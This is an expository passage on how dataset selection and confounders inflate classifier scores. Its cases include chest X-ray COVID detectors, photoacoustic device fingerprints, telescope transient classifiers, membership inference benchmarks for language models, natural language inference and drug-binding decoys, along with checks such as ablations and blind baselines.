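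Even the outside scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may overstate how well the networks detect the disease. Two hospitals can share a confounder, for instance if more men than women test positive at both. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the beam's direction in both datasets, and patient positioning differed between the classes in a similar way in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that less than half of the performance came from detecting the disease, because half of it disappeared at a new hospital and some of the rest was probably confounded too. This is a rough estimate because it treats AUC above 0.5 as a quantity that can be divided up, and the experiments do not measure how much of the remainder was confounded.

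When every positive comes from one source and every negative from another, the standard corrections fail. Some of them train a network to ignore the source, but ignoring everything correlated with the source would mean ignoring the disease too. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, where the three researchers worked, Janizek said that the available techniques can help when the association is milder but not when it is perfect.

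Collecting both classes in the same place is more effective. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, compared two COVID-19 classifiers trained on datasets of similar size. One dataset was COVIDx, which is public and comes from a project whose data DeGrave and colleagues had tried to imitate. The other came from the Henry Ford hospitals in the United States, where positives and negatives were collected at the same sites in the same months and labelled using laboratory tests.

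| Training data | Held-out AUC | AUC on three outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

A developer who chose between the two by held-out score would pick the one that barely works. The lower score of 0.78 is probably close to the best achievable from X-rays on this task, although the hospitals could still share a confounder that inflates all four Henry Ford scores.

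Zhang and colleagues also tested for these traces directly. They randomly split 46,894 X-rays of people with no findings into two groups, altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Nobody in either group had any disease, so the network could not learn to detect it. They then applied these "shortcut detectives" to the COVID-19 datasets. On COVIDx, the sharpness network separated positives from negatives with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast network with an AUC of 0.81. On three collections curated by medical professionals, including one from Valencia with its own negatives, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Contrast and sharpness are difficult confounders to remove because they can't be cropped out like a marker, and because lung disease also appears as a change in contrast.

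A classifier can learn differences much smaller than those between hospitals or collections. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four machines of the same model, which send laser pulses into the body and record the sound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. One machine had a few broken sensors and produced rings of electrical noise. In another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The machines also differed in laser energy and in the membrane at the tip of the probe.

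The researchers used two of these machines for their experiments with patients, and wrote a five-step correction to remove the differences between their images. The corrected images looked much more alike, but a network could still identify which machine took an image with an AUC of 1.0. From a patch of tissue 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the picture, it reached 0.98 with all six wavelengths of light and 0.74 with only one. Identifying the machine was far easier than detecting peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, for which networks reached an AUC of only about 0.77 on unconfounded data.

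Bender and colleagues then controlled how well the device predicted the label. Each training set had 96 people, half of them healthy and half scanned on each device, and they varied the share of healthy people scanned on device 1. At 50%, there is no link between device and disease, and at 100%, device 1 scanned all the healthy people and device 2 all the patients. The AUCs below come from their supplement.

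| Share of healthy people from device 1, and of patients from device 2 | Test set with the same link | Test set with no link | Test set with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 62.5% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 87.5% | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The second column shows the score a builder would get from an ordinary held-out set, and it rises as the classifier gets worse. In the bottom row, the network detected only the machine, so it ranked every pair wrongly once the machines were swapped. A builder would have even less warning in the 62.5% row, where the held-out score is the same as for the unconfounded classifier. The test set had only 64 people, and the 95% interval for the unconfounded score of 0.77 runs from 0.64 to 0.88, so differences of a few points could be chance. The overall pattern is much larger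 than that uncertainty, and it also appeared with a second type of network.

The two machines were different versions, one with European certification and one without, so two machines of the same version might leave weaker traces. But the problem can also arise with a single machine. Bender and colleagues point out that sensors wear out and software changes, so one machine leaves different traces in different months. If a clinic scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers later, a classifier can separate the two groups by when they were scanned. Tests of whether a language model was trained on a document have the same weakness when one class of documents is older than the other.

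### Different processing

Storing two classes in different file formats can create a difference between them. Cameras and websites usually store photographs as JPEG files, which compress an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, discarding fine detail and leaving a faint grid. People who generate images for research often save them as PNG files, which discard nothing. If a detector of AI-generated images is trained on real images stored as JPEGs and generated images stored as PNGs, it can separate the classes by detecting the grid. It would then tend to classify generated images as real once they had been posted online as JPEGs, and posted images are the ones for which a detector is most needed.

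Image size causes the same problem. Generators typically produce images in a few fixed sizes, while photographs come in many, so resizing everything to fit a network smooths the two classes by different amounts. Converting all the files to JPEG at the end does not fully remove the difference in compression, because the photographs will have been compressed twice and the generated images only once.

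Measurements on medical images suggest how large such differences can be. RoentGen, a model that generates chest X-rays from text descriptions, was trained on a hospital collection called MIMIC. Zhang and colleagues used it to produce 943 X-rays with no findings and compared them with 1,000 real ones from MIMIC. Their contrast detective, trained only on real X-rays, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.05, meaning that it gave the generated image the higher score in 95% of pairs. The sharpness detective separated them much less well, with an AUC of 0.37. The generated X-rays looked convincing, and the text prompt described the same healthy lungs as in the real ones.

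Contrast does identify these particular X-rays as generated, so it is arguably a legitimate clue, but it is a fragile one. Anyone could adjust it with a standard image editor, and a later version of the generator might not produce the same contrast. Using generated X-rays to fill out a scarce disease class is more dangerous, because a network could then learn to classify the generator's contrast as disease.

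The two GOTO classes differed in processing as well, since the stars came from unsubtracted images and the bogus detections from subtracted ones. An unsubtracted image has a background glow from the sky, while a difference image has a background close to zero. Left alone, the average brightness of an empty corner would have separated the classes. Mong and colleagues therefore rescaled every pixel value p using the median m and the standard deviation σ of its 21-by-21 square:

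f(p) = sign(p − m) × log₁₀(1 + |p − m| / σ)

Subtracting the median puts both backgrounds at zero, and dividing by σ gives both the same noise scale. Subtler traces of image subtraction can remain, because it combines the noise of two images and blurs one to match the other. It also creates masked pixels around bright stars, and the researchers filled those pixels with the median.

The classifier still worked despite these traces. For their main test, Mong and colleagues used 33,511 detections of known minor planets, which appear in a recent image but not in the earlier one because they move across the sky. The bogus examples came from the same difference images, so the classifier could not separate the two classes by image type. With the threshold set to accept 1% of the bogus detections, the random forest found 94.8% of the minor planets. A difference in processing between the training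 classes is therefore a reason to test a classifier on data without that difference, though the classifier may still perform well.

Minor planets are an easier test than exploding stars, though, because they usually cross empty sky and leave a clean point of light after image subtraction. An exploding star often appears on top of a galaxy.

### Artificial examples

When positive examples are rare, builders can make them. Astronomers add simulated points of light to real images, run the images through the usual subtraction, and label whatever remains as "real". Mong and colleagues compared a random forest trained this way with one trained on ordinary stars. At the same rate of false alarms, the forest trained on simulated points found 91.9% of the minor planets and the other found 94.8%, even though both classes in the simulated training set had gone through the same subtraction. They suggest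 that simulated points never capture the full range of shapes that real ones take. Their simulated points also came from only one patch of sky and two of the telescope's four units.

Anyone who simulates examples must also decide where to put each one, and this decision is a selection rule. Lee, Paek and colleagues (2025) tested its effect in *Investigating the Effects of Point Source Injection Strategies on KMTNet Real/Bogus Classification*. They wanted a classifier that could find the brief glow that may follow a collision between dense stars in images from KMTNet, a network of three telescopes in Chile, South Africa and Australia. They added 18,000 points of light to six images at random positions. In separate copies of the same images, they added 19,203 points near known galaxies, 85% of them within 2.1 arcseconds of the galaxy, which is about the width of a blurred star. Both training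 sets used the same 59,312 bogus examples, so the two sets of classifiers differed only in their positive examples.

All the classifiers did well on held-out examples. Lee and colleagues then tested them on real observations. The results below are averages over ten networks of each kind. In the mixed training set, half the positives came from each scheme.

| Real test images | Random positions | Near galaxies | Mixed |
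|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images of transients, found | 50% | 85% | 99% |
| 64 distinct asteroids, found | 97% | 45% | 98% |
| 97 ambiguous asteroids, found | 64% | 1% | 54% |
| 44,427 bogus detections, rejected | 93% | 76% | 76% |

Transients are objects that appear and fade, such as exploding stars. The difference between 50% and 85% is only three or four images, because it comes from ten images of four events. The asteroid results are much more reliable. Most positives in the second training set had a galaxy beside them, and the networks learned to use the galaxy as a sign of a real object. An asteroid's position is unrelated to galaxies, so the networks rejected the asteroids. Over the whole test set, which also included 128 other real detections, the near-galaxy classifiers had an AUC of 0.53, close to guessing.

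The same placement rule caused false alarms. A point added very near a galaxy's centre looks like a star that has brightened, and the networks classified many variable stars as real, though the project counted them as bogus. When Lee and colleagues removed points within 1.15 arcseconds of a galaxy from the mixed set, false alarms fell from about 10,800 to 7,800, but detection of the ten transient images also fell, from 99% to 84%.

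Whether the galaxy was a bad clue depends on the deployment pool. Exploding stars do occur in galaxies, so in a search for those alone, it made sense for the near-galaxy classifiers to give galaxies some weight. They gave them too much because the builder had put a galaxy beside nearly every positive. A single score can also hide the effect of where the builder placed the positives. On test sets with equal numbers of real and bogus detections, the random-position classifiers had the best accuracy, 87%, against 81% for the best mixed set. But only 10 of the 299 real images were confirmed transients, and the random-position classifiers missed those half the time.

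The simulation may also leave a trace. When Lee and colleagues simulated points of light, they added noise to each pixel that could take only three values, while real noise varies continuously. Later steps blur this pattern and add more noise, and their experiment was about placement, so it doesn't show whether the networks learned to use the pattern. All the classifiers were less accurate on real images than on simulated ones, as expected if they relied partly on such traces, but a change in observing conditions could have had the same effect.

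Dataset builders can also select artificial negatives by rule, as chemists do with "decoy" molecules, which they presume to be inactive. The selection rule can likewise give the negatives traits that distinguish them from the positives.

### Leaving out the hard cases

Finally, classes can differ because of which people a study includes, even when equipment and processing are the same. Suppose researchers evaluate a blood test by comparing healthy volunteers with patients who have an advanced disease. Every label may be right and the laboratory may treat every sample alike, but the study leaves out the people doctors find hard to diagnose: patients with mild disease and people with similar symptoms from another cause. Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion a spectrum effect, because the study covers only the two ends of the spectrum of illness.

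A hypothetical blood marker shows how much the choice of groups can affect a test's measured accuracy. Suppose the marker's level has a standard deviation of 1 within each group and averages 0 in healthy volunteers, 1 in people with a different illness, 1.5 in mild patients and 3 in severe ones. For two groups whose averages differ by d, the AUC is Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC for separating severe patients from healthy volunteers is Φ(2.12), or 0.98. In the clinic, the test has to separate patients from people with the other illness. There the AUC is Φ(1.41), or 0.92, for severe patients and Φ(0.35), or 0.64, for mild ones. If half the patients are mild and half are severe, the overall AUC is the average of the two, 0.78.

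The marker does respond to the disease, so the classifier isn't useless, but 0.98 measures how well it separates severe patients from healthy volunteers, which doctors don't need a test to do. When the classifier uses many features instead of one, this choice of examples also harms training, because severe patients differ from healthy volunteers in everything that goes with being ill, such as weight loss, medication and time spent in bed. A flexible classifier can learn to detect illness in general and would then give high scores to people with the other disease.

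The photoacoustic study has a milder version of this design. Its positives were patients whose arteries already caused them pain when walking, and its negatives were healthy volunteers. It didn't include patients with narrowed arteries but no symptoms, or people whose legs hurt for other reasons. The patients were also older than the volunteers, with an average age of 72 against 66. Bender and colleagues balanced their test set by machine and sex but don't mention balancing it by age. The AUC of 0.77 is a sound baseline for measuring the effect of the machines, but it may overestimate how well the method would work in a clinic.

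Spectrum effects can also look like confounding by source, since both produce a high held-out score and a lower one elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether a spectrum effect explained the drop from 0.992 to 0.76. Most of their first set of positives came from scientific papers, whose authors would naturally choose X-rays with visible signs of COVID-19. The Spanish positives had only a positive laboratory test, and some of those patients' lungs may have looked normal. If that explained the drop, it should have shrunk when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The gap persisted, so the difference in sources is the better explanation.

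A filter can unintentionally remove the hard cases. To assemble part of their test set, Lee and colleagues started with 13 million detections, removed those that failed basic quality checks, and then discarded any that an earlier classifier had scored below 0.5. People labelled the rest by eye. The score cutoff removed every real object that the earlier classifier had missed. The random-position networks found 91% of the 128 real objects that remained, which is probably a higher share than they would find among real objects in general. The cutoff also kept only the bogus detections that the earlier classifier had misclassified as real, so the false-alarm rates in the test are probably higher than they would be on unfiltered detections. As in Cook's simulation, selecting test cases by a score changed the test but not the classifier being tested.

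Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a removed case was hard or mislabelled. Mong and colleagues removed variable stars from the bogus half of their minor-planet test, which shrank the whole test set by about 4%. They reasoned that a variable star really does change in brightness, so labelling it bogus would penalise the classifier for a correct answer. Lee and colleagues kept variable stars as bogus because they were looking for objects that had been absent before, and variable stars were a major source of false alarms. Both choices are defensible, but they define different target properties, so the two studies' false-alarm rates are not comparable.

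The five routes call for different first checks. Most of these need only the records of how the builder assembled the classes.

| Route | Typical trace | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quality requirements on one class | One class is tidier, more formal or shorter, and has no flagged cases | Apply each class's filter to the other class and count how many examples fail |
| Different sources or equipment | Markers, contrast, noise patterns, position of the patient | Count the examples of each class by source, device and date, and look for empty or lopsided cells |
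| Different processing | Compression grid, image size, background level | Compare file formats, dimensions and processing steps between the classes |
| Artificial examples | Simulated shapes and noise, or a typical setting such as a nearby galaxy | Test on real positives and report each kind separately |
| Leaving out the hard cases | A gap between the classes in severity or visibility | List every exclusion and compare the remaining cases with the deployment pool |

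## Removing the selection features, or using nothing else

A dataset's records can show that its two classes went through different filters, but not how much a classifier could gain from the difference. Two experiments can measure that gain. An ablation removes the suspected selection features from the input and retrains the classifier. A selection-only baseline keeps those features and removes everything that could carry the target property, so any performance above chance must come from confounders.

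### How to run the two tests

An ablation tests a specific suspicion, for instance that file compression separates the classes. The researcher removes or equalises that feature in every example, retrains from scratch with the same settings, and compares the new held-out score with the old one. Repeating this with different random seeds shows how much the score varies by chance. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* audits programs that predict which proteins interact in the same way, by proposing a bias, changing the data or the model to exclude it, retraining, and comparing the performance.

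Masking a feature in a finished classifier shows whether that classifier relies on it, while retraining without the feature shows whether the other features are enough. The two results can differ completely, as they did for Shah and colleagues' networks, which depended on the simple feature when it was available but did perfectly well when trained without it.

To build a selection-only baseline, the researcher removes the part of the input that could carry the target property and trains a classifier on the rest with the same labels. This sets the first term of the log-odds identity to zero and leaves only the selection term. If selection left no traces, the baseline should do no better than chance on held-out examples. Removing every sign of the target is difficult. For example, a chest X-ray with the lungs blacked out may still show a breathing tube, which is evidence of illness as well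 as of where the picture was taken.

The two results are most informative together.

| | Baseline near chance | Baseline well above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Score survives ablation | The suspected features matter little, though unsuspected confounders may remain | Selection left usable traces, and the remaining features carry the target, stand-ins for the removed features, or both |
| Score collapses after ablation | The removed features probably carried the target, or the baseline was too weak to find the traces | The original score probably came largely from selection |

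The top right cell is the hardest to interpret, because the full classifier could be using either signal.

### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a text was in a language model's training data. Researchers call the texts that were in it members and the rest non-members. Few developers of large models now publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer what it contained. Authors and publishers want evidence that a company trained a model on their books. Privacy auditors want to know whether someone could tell from a model that it was trained on a person's confidential records, and researchers need to know whether the questions they test a model on were in its training data.

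A method for testing whether a model trained on a text is called an attack, even when its user has good intentions. The simplest attack measures the model's loss on the text. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average of −log(probability) over the text. The loss would be 0.69 if every token had a probability of one half, and 3.0 if every token had a probability of one in twenty. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that the model trained on the text. Predictable prose has a low loss even if the model never trained on it, so other attacks try to correct for predictability. One subtracts the loss of a second model on the same text. Another, Min-K% Prob, uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

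To test an attack, researchers need texts whose membership they know. They can train a small model on a random half of a dataset and keep the other half as non-members. Training a large language model this way costs too much, so from 2023 researchers began to collect both classes after a model's release. They took members from sources that the developer had probably used, and non-members from the same sources after the training data's cutoff date. The test set WikiMIA, for example, contrasts Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 with pages about events after the start of 2023. BookMIA contrasts excerpts from books that OpenAI's GPT-3 had memorised with excerpts from books first published in 2023 or later.

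The attacks reached AUCs of up to 0.88 on these test sets. But the members were older than the non-members, and anyone can estimate a text's age without access to the model.

### Classifiers that never query the model

The selection-only baseline is unusually clean in membership inference because the evidence of membership lies in how the model responds to the text, and a classifier that reads the text without querying the model has no access to that evidence. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built such blind classifiers for eight test sets. Some looked for dates, some counted words regardless of order (bag-of-words), and some searched for short strings that occur in many members and few non-members.

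The table compares them with the best published attack on each test set, using the measure that earlier researchers reported. "Recall at 1%" is the share of members that a method finds when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members (guessing would find 1%).

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Recall at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
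| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one | Recall at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | Recall at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Recall at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Recall at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Three of these leads are under one percentage point and could be chance. The blind classifiers also learned from labelled members and non-members of each test set, an advantage that a simple loss-based attack lacks. The test sets are still flawed despite these two caveats, because even a tie means that a method could reach the published score without detecting any trace of training.

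The rules were often trivial. On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in the text fell before 2023 gave a recall of 52.3%, better than the best attack. In the first set of scientific papers from arXiv, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if everything it cited dated from before 2022. This found 10.6% of members with no false alarms.

Several of the test sets' creators had foreseen the problem and tried to remove the cue. One group took its member arXiv papers from February 2023 and its non-member papers from March 2023. But OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, and a large computer-vision conference had its deadline on March 8, so terms linked to these two events were about 25 times as common in the March papers. The same group had earlier chosen Gutenberg books with similar publication dates for members and non-members, all between 1850 and 1910. But the member books went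 up on the Gutenberg website before February 2019 and the non-member books after it, and in between the site changed the ending of some links from ".htm" to ".html".

The LAION-MI dataset goes further. Its non-members' captions were translated into English to match the members', and it keeps only a subset on which a classifier trained to tell the two apart did badly. The members' captions still contained a few stray Russian letters and special spaces that the translation program never produced. The most common of these characters appeared in only 0.6% of members, so it would barely affect an AUC, but it appeared in almost no non-members. A baseline therefore needs to be scored on its most confident answers as well as on average over all cases.

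Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, independently reached the same conclusion, and the two groups released their papers within a week of each other. Meeus and colleagues tested six datasets with one deliberately crude classifier, a random forest whose trees could make at most two successive splits on the counts of words that appeared in at least 5% of the training documents.

| Test set | Bag-of-words AUC | AUC first reported for an attack | Some telling words |
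|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA | 0.94 | 0.88 | didn, upon |
| Gutenberg, whole books | 0.997 | 0.86 | ebook, http |
| Gutenberg, first and last tenth removed | 0.89 | | mediæval |
| arXiv papers | 0.69 | 0.68 | 2007, 2010 |
| ArXivMIA (abstracts) | 0.60 | | training, github |
| StackMIA (questions and answers) | 0.61 | | magnetic, people |

Meeus had also led the work that produced the Gutenberg and arXiv sets, so this partly corrected the group's earlier results.

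### Do the attacks detect age too?

A blind classifier's success proves that the cue exists but doesn't prove that the attacks use it. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence. Duan and colleagues attacked Pythia, a family of models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The Pile's creators withheld an official test set at random, so members and non-members come from the same sources and dates. On Wikipedia articles, the best of five attacks had an AUC of 0.579 against the largest model, with 12 billion parameters. They then replaced the non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the members. The AUC of the same attack on the same model rose to 0.796.

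The likely reason is that newer articles mention people, events and terms that were absent from the model's training data, which makes their loss high. More than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the ordinary non-members also occur somewhere in the Pile, compared with 13.9% of those in the newer ones. An attack tuned on such data would tend to classify any sufficiently old text as a member. This error is especially serious in a copyright claim, because the disputed book is usually old enough for the developer to have used it, and the attack would tend to classify it as a member whether or not the developer did.

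Das and colleagues recommend comparing every attack with a strong blind baseline instead of with chance (0.5). Meeus and colleagues object that when the blind classifier scores 0.99, an attack has almost no room to do better, even if it does detect training. They add that the baseline gives only a lower limit on what the text reveals, so an attack that beats it may be using a subtler cue in the text. A more sensitive comparison would be to train one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the attack's score, and measure how much the score improves the result. Any gain could still come from a cue that the text-only classifier missed.

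### What remains on random splits

With a random split, the text gives no systematic clue to membership, and the attacks lose most of their success. Duan and colleagues found no AUC above 0.6 in any part of the Pile except GitHub, a collection of computer code. Meeus and colleagues ran 11 attacks on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, including several with large reported improvements on WikiMIA. Across six parts of the Pile, the attacks' AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.54, while the bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.53.

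These results cover attacks published up to 2024, on models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Duan and colleagues found that attacks do somewhat better on larger models, and better still on models trained on the same text many times. Weak scores on Pythia therefore don't rule out detecting whether a newer or larger model was trained on a particular text.

The attacks can still detect strong memorisation. Researchers had earlier inserted artificial sentences, called copyright traps, into the training data of CroissantLLM and held out others from the same generator as non-members. When a trap appeared 1,000 times in training, the best attack reached 0.70, compared with 0.54 for bag-of-words. With ten repetitions, most attacks were close to guessing. The Pile models seem to memorise much less of a typical document, which appeared about once in their training data.

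The exception for GitHub is another confounder. Members and non-members share a lot of text, especially in code, so Duan and colleagues discarded non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. As an experiment, they also tried a much stricter filter that kept only non-members with at most 20% of their seven-word sequences in the Pile. They applied both filters only to non-members. The table shows scores under each filter for the attack that did best under the strict one, run against the 12-billion-parameter model. It also shows Meeus and colleagues' bag-of-words results on the released data.

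| Part of the Pile | Attack, mild filter | Attack, strict filter | Bag-of-words, mild filter | Bag-of-words, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| PubMed Central | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| arXiv | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GitHub | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Without any filter, the bag-of-words classifier scored 0.51 on GitHub. The mild filter raised the score to 0.68, because so much code is repeated that the non-members it left were mostly unusual. Duan and colleagues had warned that the strict filter would make the classes differ and advised against using it for benchmarks. The bag-of-words score shows that, for code, the mild filter had already made them differ.

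A non-member that consists mostly of sentences from the training data is a poor negative example. Famous passages from a book may also be widespread on the web, so a model may have trained on them even if its developer never used the book. Filtering out such cases makes the question clearer but the classes less comparable.

### Benchmarks solved from half the input

Some tasks involve judging the relationship between two things, so a selection-only baseline is easy to build by withholding one of them. In natural language inference, a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides, for example, whether the hypothesis follows from the premise or contradicts it. The hypothesis "The man is asleep" contradicts the premise "A man is playing a guitar" but may follow from a different premise, so a program that never sees the premise cannot check the relationship.

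*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested a classifier that sees only the hypothesis on ten datasets. On six of them, it did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, which is the right baseline when the classes are unequal. The paper traces this to irregularities in word choice and grammar, which can arise when writers know the label before they write. For example, if writers often contradict a sentence by starting with "Nobody", that word becomes a sign of contradiction whatever the premise. The paper recommends that anyone presenting a new model also report how a version of it does on the hypotheses alone.

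An ablation isn't possible here because the words that predict the label are in the hypothesis, and removing the hypothesis would remove the task. The baseline can show that a dataset is compromised, but separating the two signals requires different data.

Drug discovery has the same structure, with a protein and a small molecule in place of the two sentences. The classifier predicts whether the molecule will bind to the protein. Laboratories publish many molecules that bind, called actives, but far fewer that they have shown not to, so dataset builders add decoys, which are molecules they presume to be inactive. DUD-E, a widely used collection, has 22,886 actives for 102 proteins and over a million decoys. If the decoys were lighter than the actives, a classifier could succeed by weight alone. DUD-E therefore uses decoys with physical properties similar to those of the actives, but with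 a different arrangement of atoms to reduce the chance that they bind. This second condition selects only the negatives, and it selects them by their arrangement of atoms, which is part of the classifier's input.

Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, trained neural networks on three-dimensional models of each molecule sitting in the protein's binding pocket. For the baseline, they replaced the protein with a single dummy atom. Both versions had an average AUC of 0.98 across the 102 proteins, and their AUCs for individual proteins differed by 0.001 on average. When the researchers tested the networks trained with the protein on data without it, the average was still 0.98. So the protein was unnecessary, and the networks trained with it were not using it. Simply comparing each molecule with its nearest neighbours in the training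 set gave an AUC above 0.90 for 97 of the proteins.

This result could have a cause other than the decoys. Molecules that bind to the same protein tend to resemble each other, which Chen and colleagues call analogue bias. A classifier that learns this resemblance could help a chemist find more molecules of a familiar kind, though it would be no use for a new protein. To separate this bias from the effect of the decoys, they tested each molecule-only network on the other networks' proteins. They also replaced the decoys in the test sets with molecules that were known to bind to other proteins and had not been selected by the decoy rule.

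| Protein in the test | AUC with DUD-E decoys | AUC with other proteins' actives |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Different, with a similar function | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Different, with a different function | 0.62 | 0.50 |

A network trained on one protein's molecules should do no better than chance on an unrelated protein, but with the original decoys the average AUC was 0.62. The new negatives lowered it to 0.50, so the excess came from the decoy rule. Some AUCs were much higher than average, including 11 above 0.9 for networks tested on an enzyme called COMT after training on unrelated proteins. One of these, trained on an HIV enzyme, reached 0.998. When networks were tested on the same protein they were trained on, most of their success remained with the new negatives, which suggests that analogue bias was the larger influence there.

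Researchers often test such classifiers on proteins absent from training to expose memorisation. This did not help when Chen and colleagues trained networks on ten proteins and tested them on the other 92, because the same rule had supplied the decoys for every protein. The networks scored 0.80 on average whether or not their input included the protein, but fell to about chance with the new negatives.

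Withholding the molecule instead would also be a sensible test, and *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning* repeats the advice to run both. Published measurements favour strong binders, and if this bias is stronger for some proteins than others, the protein's identity would help to predict the answer. Better decoys are hard to make, because a decoy that resembles the actives too closely may bind. *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* reports a generator whose decoys match the actives' physical properties more closely than DUD-E's do, with almost the same average structural similarity to the actives (0.26, against 0.25 for DUD-E).

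### Ranking the suspects before training

Both tests require someone to suspect the right feature. G-AUDIT, a method from the preprint *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), narrows the search by ranking every attribute recorded about the examples. It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), which checked its method by inserting nearly invisible marks into medical images and confirming that the method found them.

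G-AUDIT gives each attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, using mutual information:

utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. Calculating it requires only the metadata. In the earlier example, 60% of the pool is clean and only the positives have to be clean. If the two classes are the same size, H(label) is 1 bit. Knowing whether an entry is clean reduces this to 0.76 bits, so the utility of cleanness is 0.24. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust utility for chance agreement, which matters for attributes with many categories.

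Detectability measures how well a classifier can recover the attribute from the input. The auditors train a network to predict the attribute, such as the patient's sex, from the image and compute the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. An attribute is a risk only if both scores are high, because a classifier can't use a confounder that it can't detect in the input.

The network might infer the attribute from the disease. For example, if most of the patients at one hospital have cancer, a network could guess the hospital by recognising cancer. Where the disease causes what appears in the image, the auditors therefore train separate predictors for diseased and healthy patients. Where the label instead depends on the input, they must not split the data this way, because that would select on a common effect and could create a false association.

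The researchers applied G-AUDIT to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

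Attributes that usually worry people, such as sex and skin colour, barely help predict the label here. The riskiest attributes are the year and the file dimensions, which probably indicate the camera or the clinic. A utility of 0.05 is larger than it sounds. Before any adjustment, a yes-or-no attribute would have about that much if it agreed with a balanced label 63% of the time.

To estimate how much damage a feature's utility could cause, Drenkow and colleagues added an obvious artificial mark with a similar utility to the images, trained a classifier, and tested it on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong answer. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and real clinics would rarely reverse the link between a feature and the correct answer completely.

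A high ranking doesn't prove that an attribute is a confounder. When the task was to predict death from intensive-care records, the method also ranked treatment with a ventilator as highly detectable. Ventilation reflects how ill a patient is, so a doctor might want the classifier to use it. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave the final judgement to people who know the field. G-AUDIT also can't rank an attribute that nobody recorded. It would have missed the change in Gutenberg's links unless somebody had listed the link format as an attribute.

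### Why removing a feature can fail

The skin lesion audit also shows how an ablation can fail. Before training any network, Drenkow and colleagues resized every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, which should have removed the original height and width. The networks could still recover both, presumably from the blur that resizing leaves or from other characteristics of the same cameras.

After a feature is removed, a classifier can often get the same information from the features that remain. When Das and colleagues discarded the formatting from the Gutenberg books and used only the text, recall fell from 55.1% to 16.6%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. When they ensured that no BookMIA author appeared in both training and test data, the AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.80. Drenkow and colleagues audited a dataset of hospital notes in which about 95% of the children's department's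 patients were Black and all the maternity and gynaecology patients were female. Even if race and sex were deleted from such records, a classifier could recover much of both from the language of each department. A partial check is to measure detectability by training a second classifier to predict the deleted feature from everything that remains.

Removing the selection features can also remove evidence of the target property. Equalising the contrast of chest X-rays, for instance, would weaken a sign of lung disease along with traces of the hospital. A classifier that had learned the target property could therefore also score lower after ablation. When Mong and colleagues' classifier did worse on tightly cropped telescope images, the lost pixels might have held traces of selection or part of the objects' true shape.

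Researchers in medicine and psychology often prefer confound regression to removing features outright. For each feature, they fit a straight line that predicts it from the confounder, subtract the prediction, and train the classifier on what is left. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can add information about the confounder rather than remove it, even though the new features have no linear relationship with the confounder in the training data.

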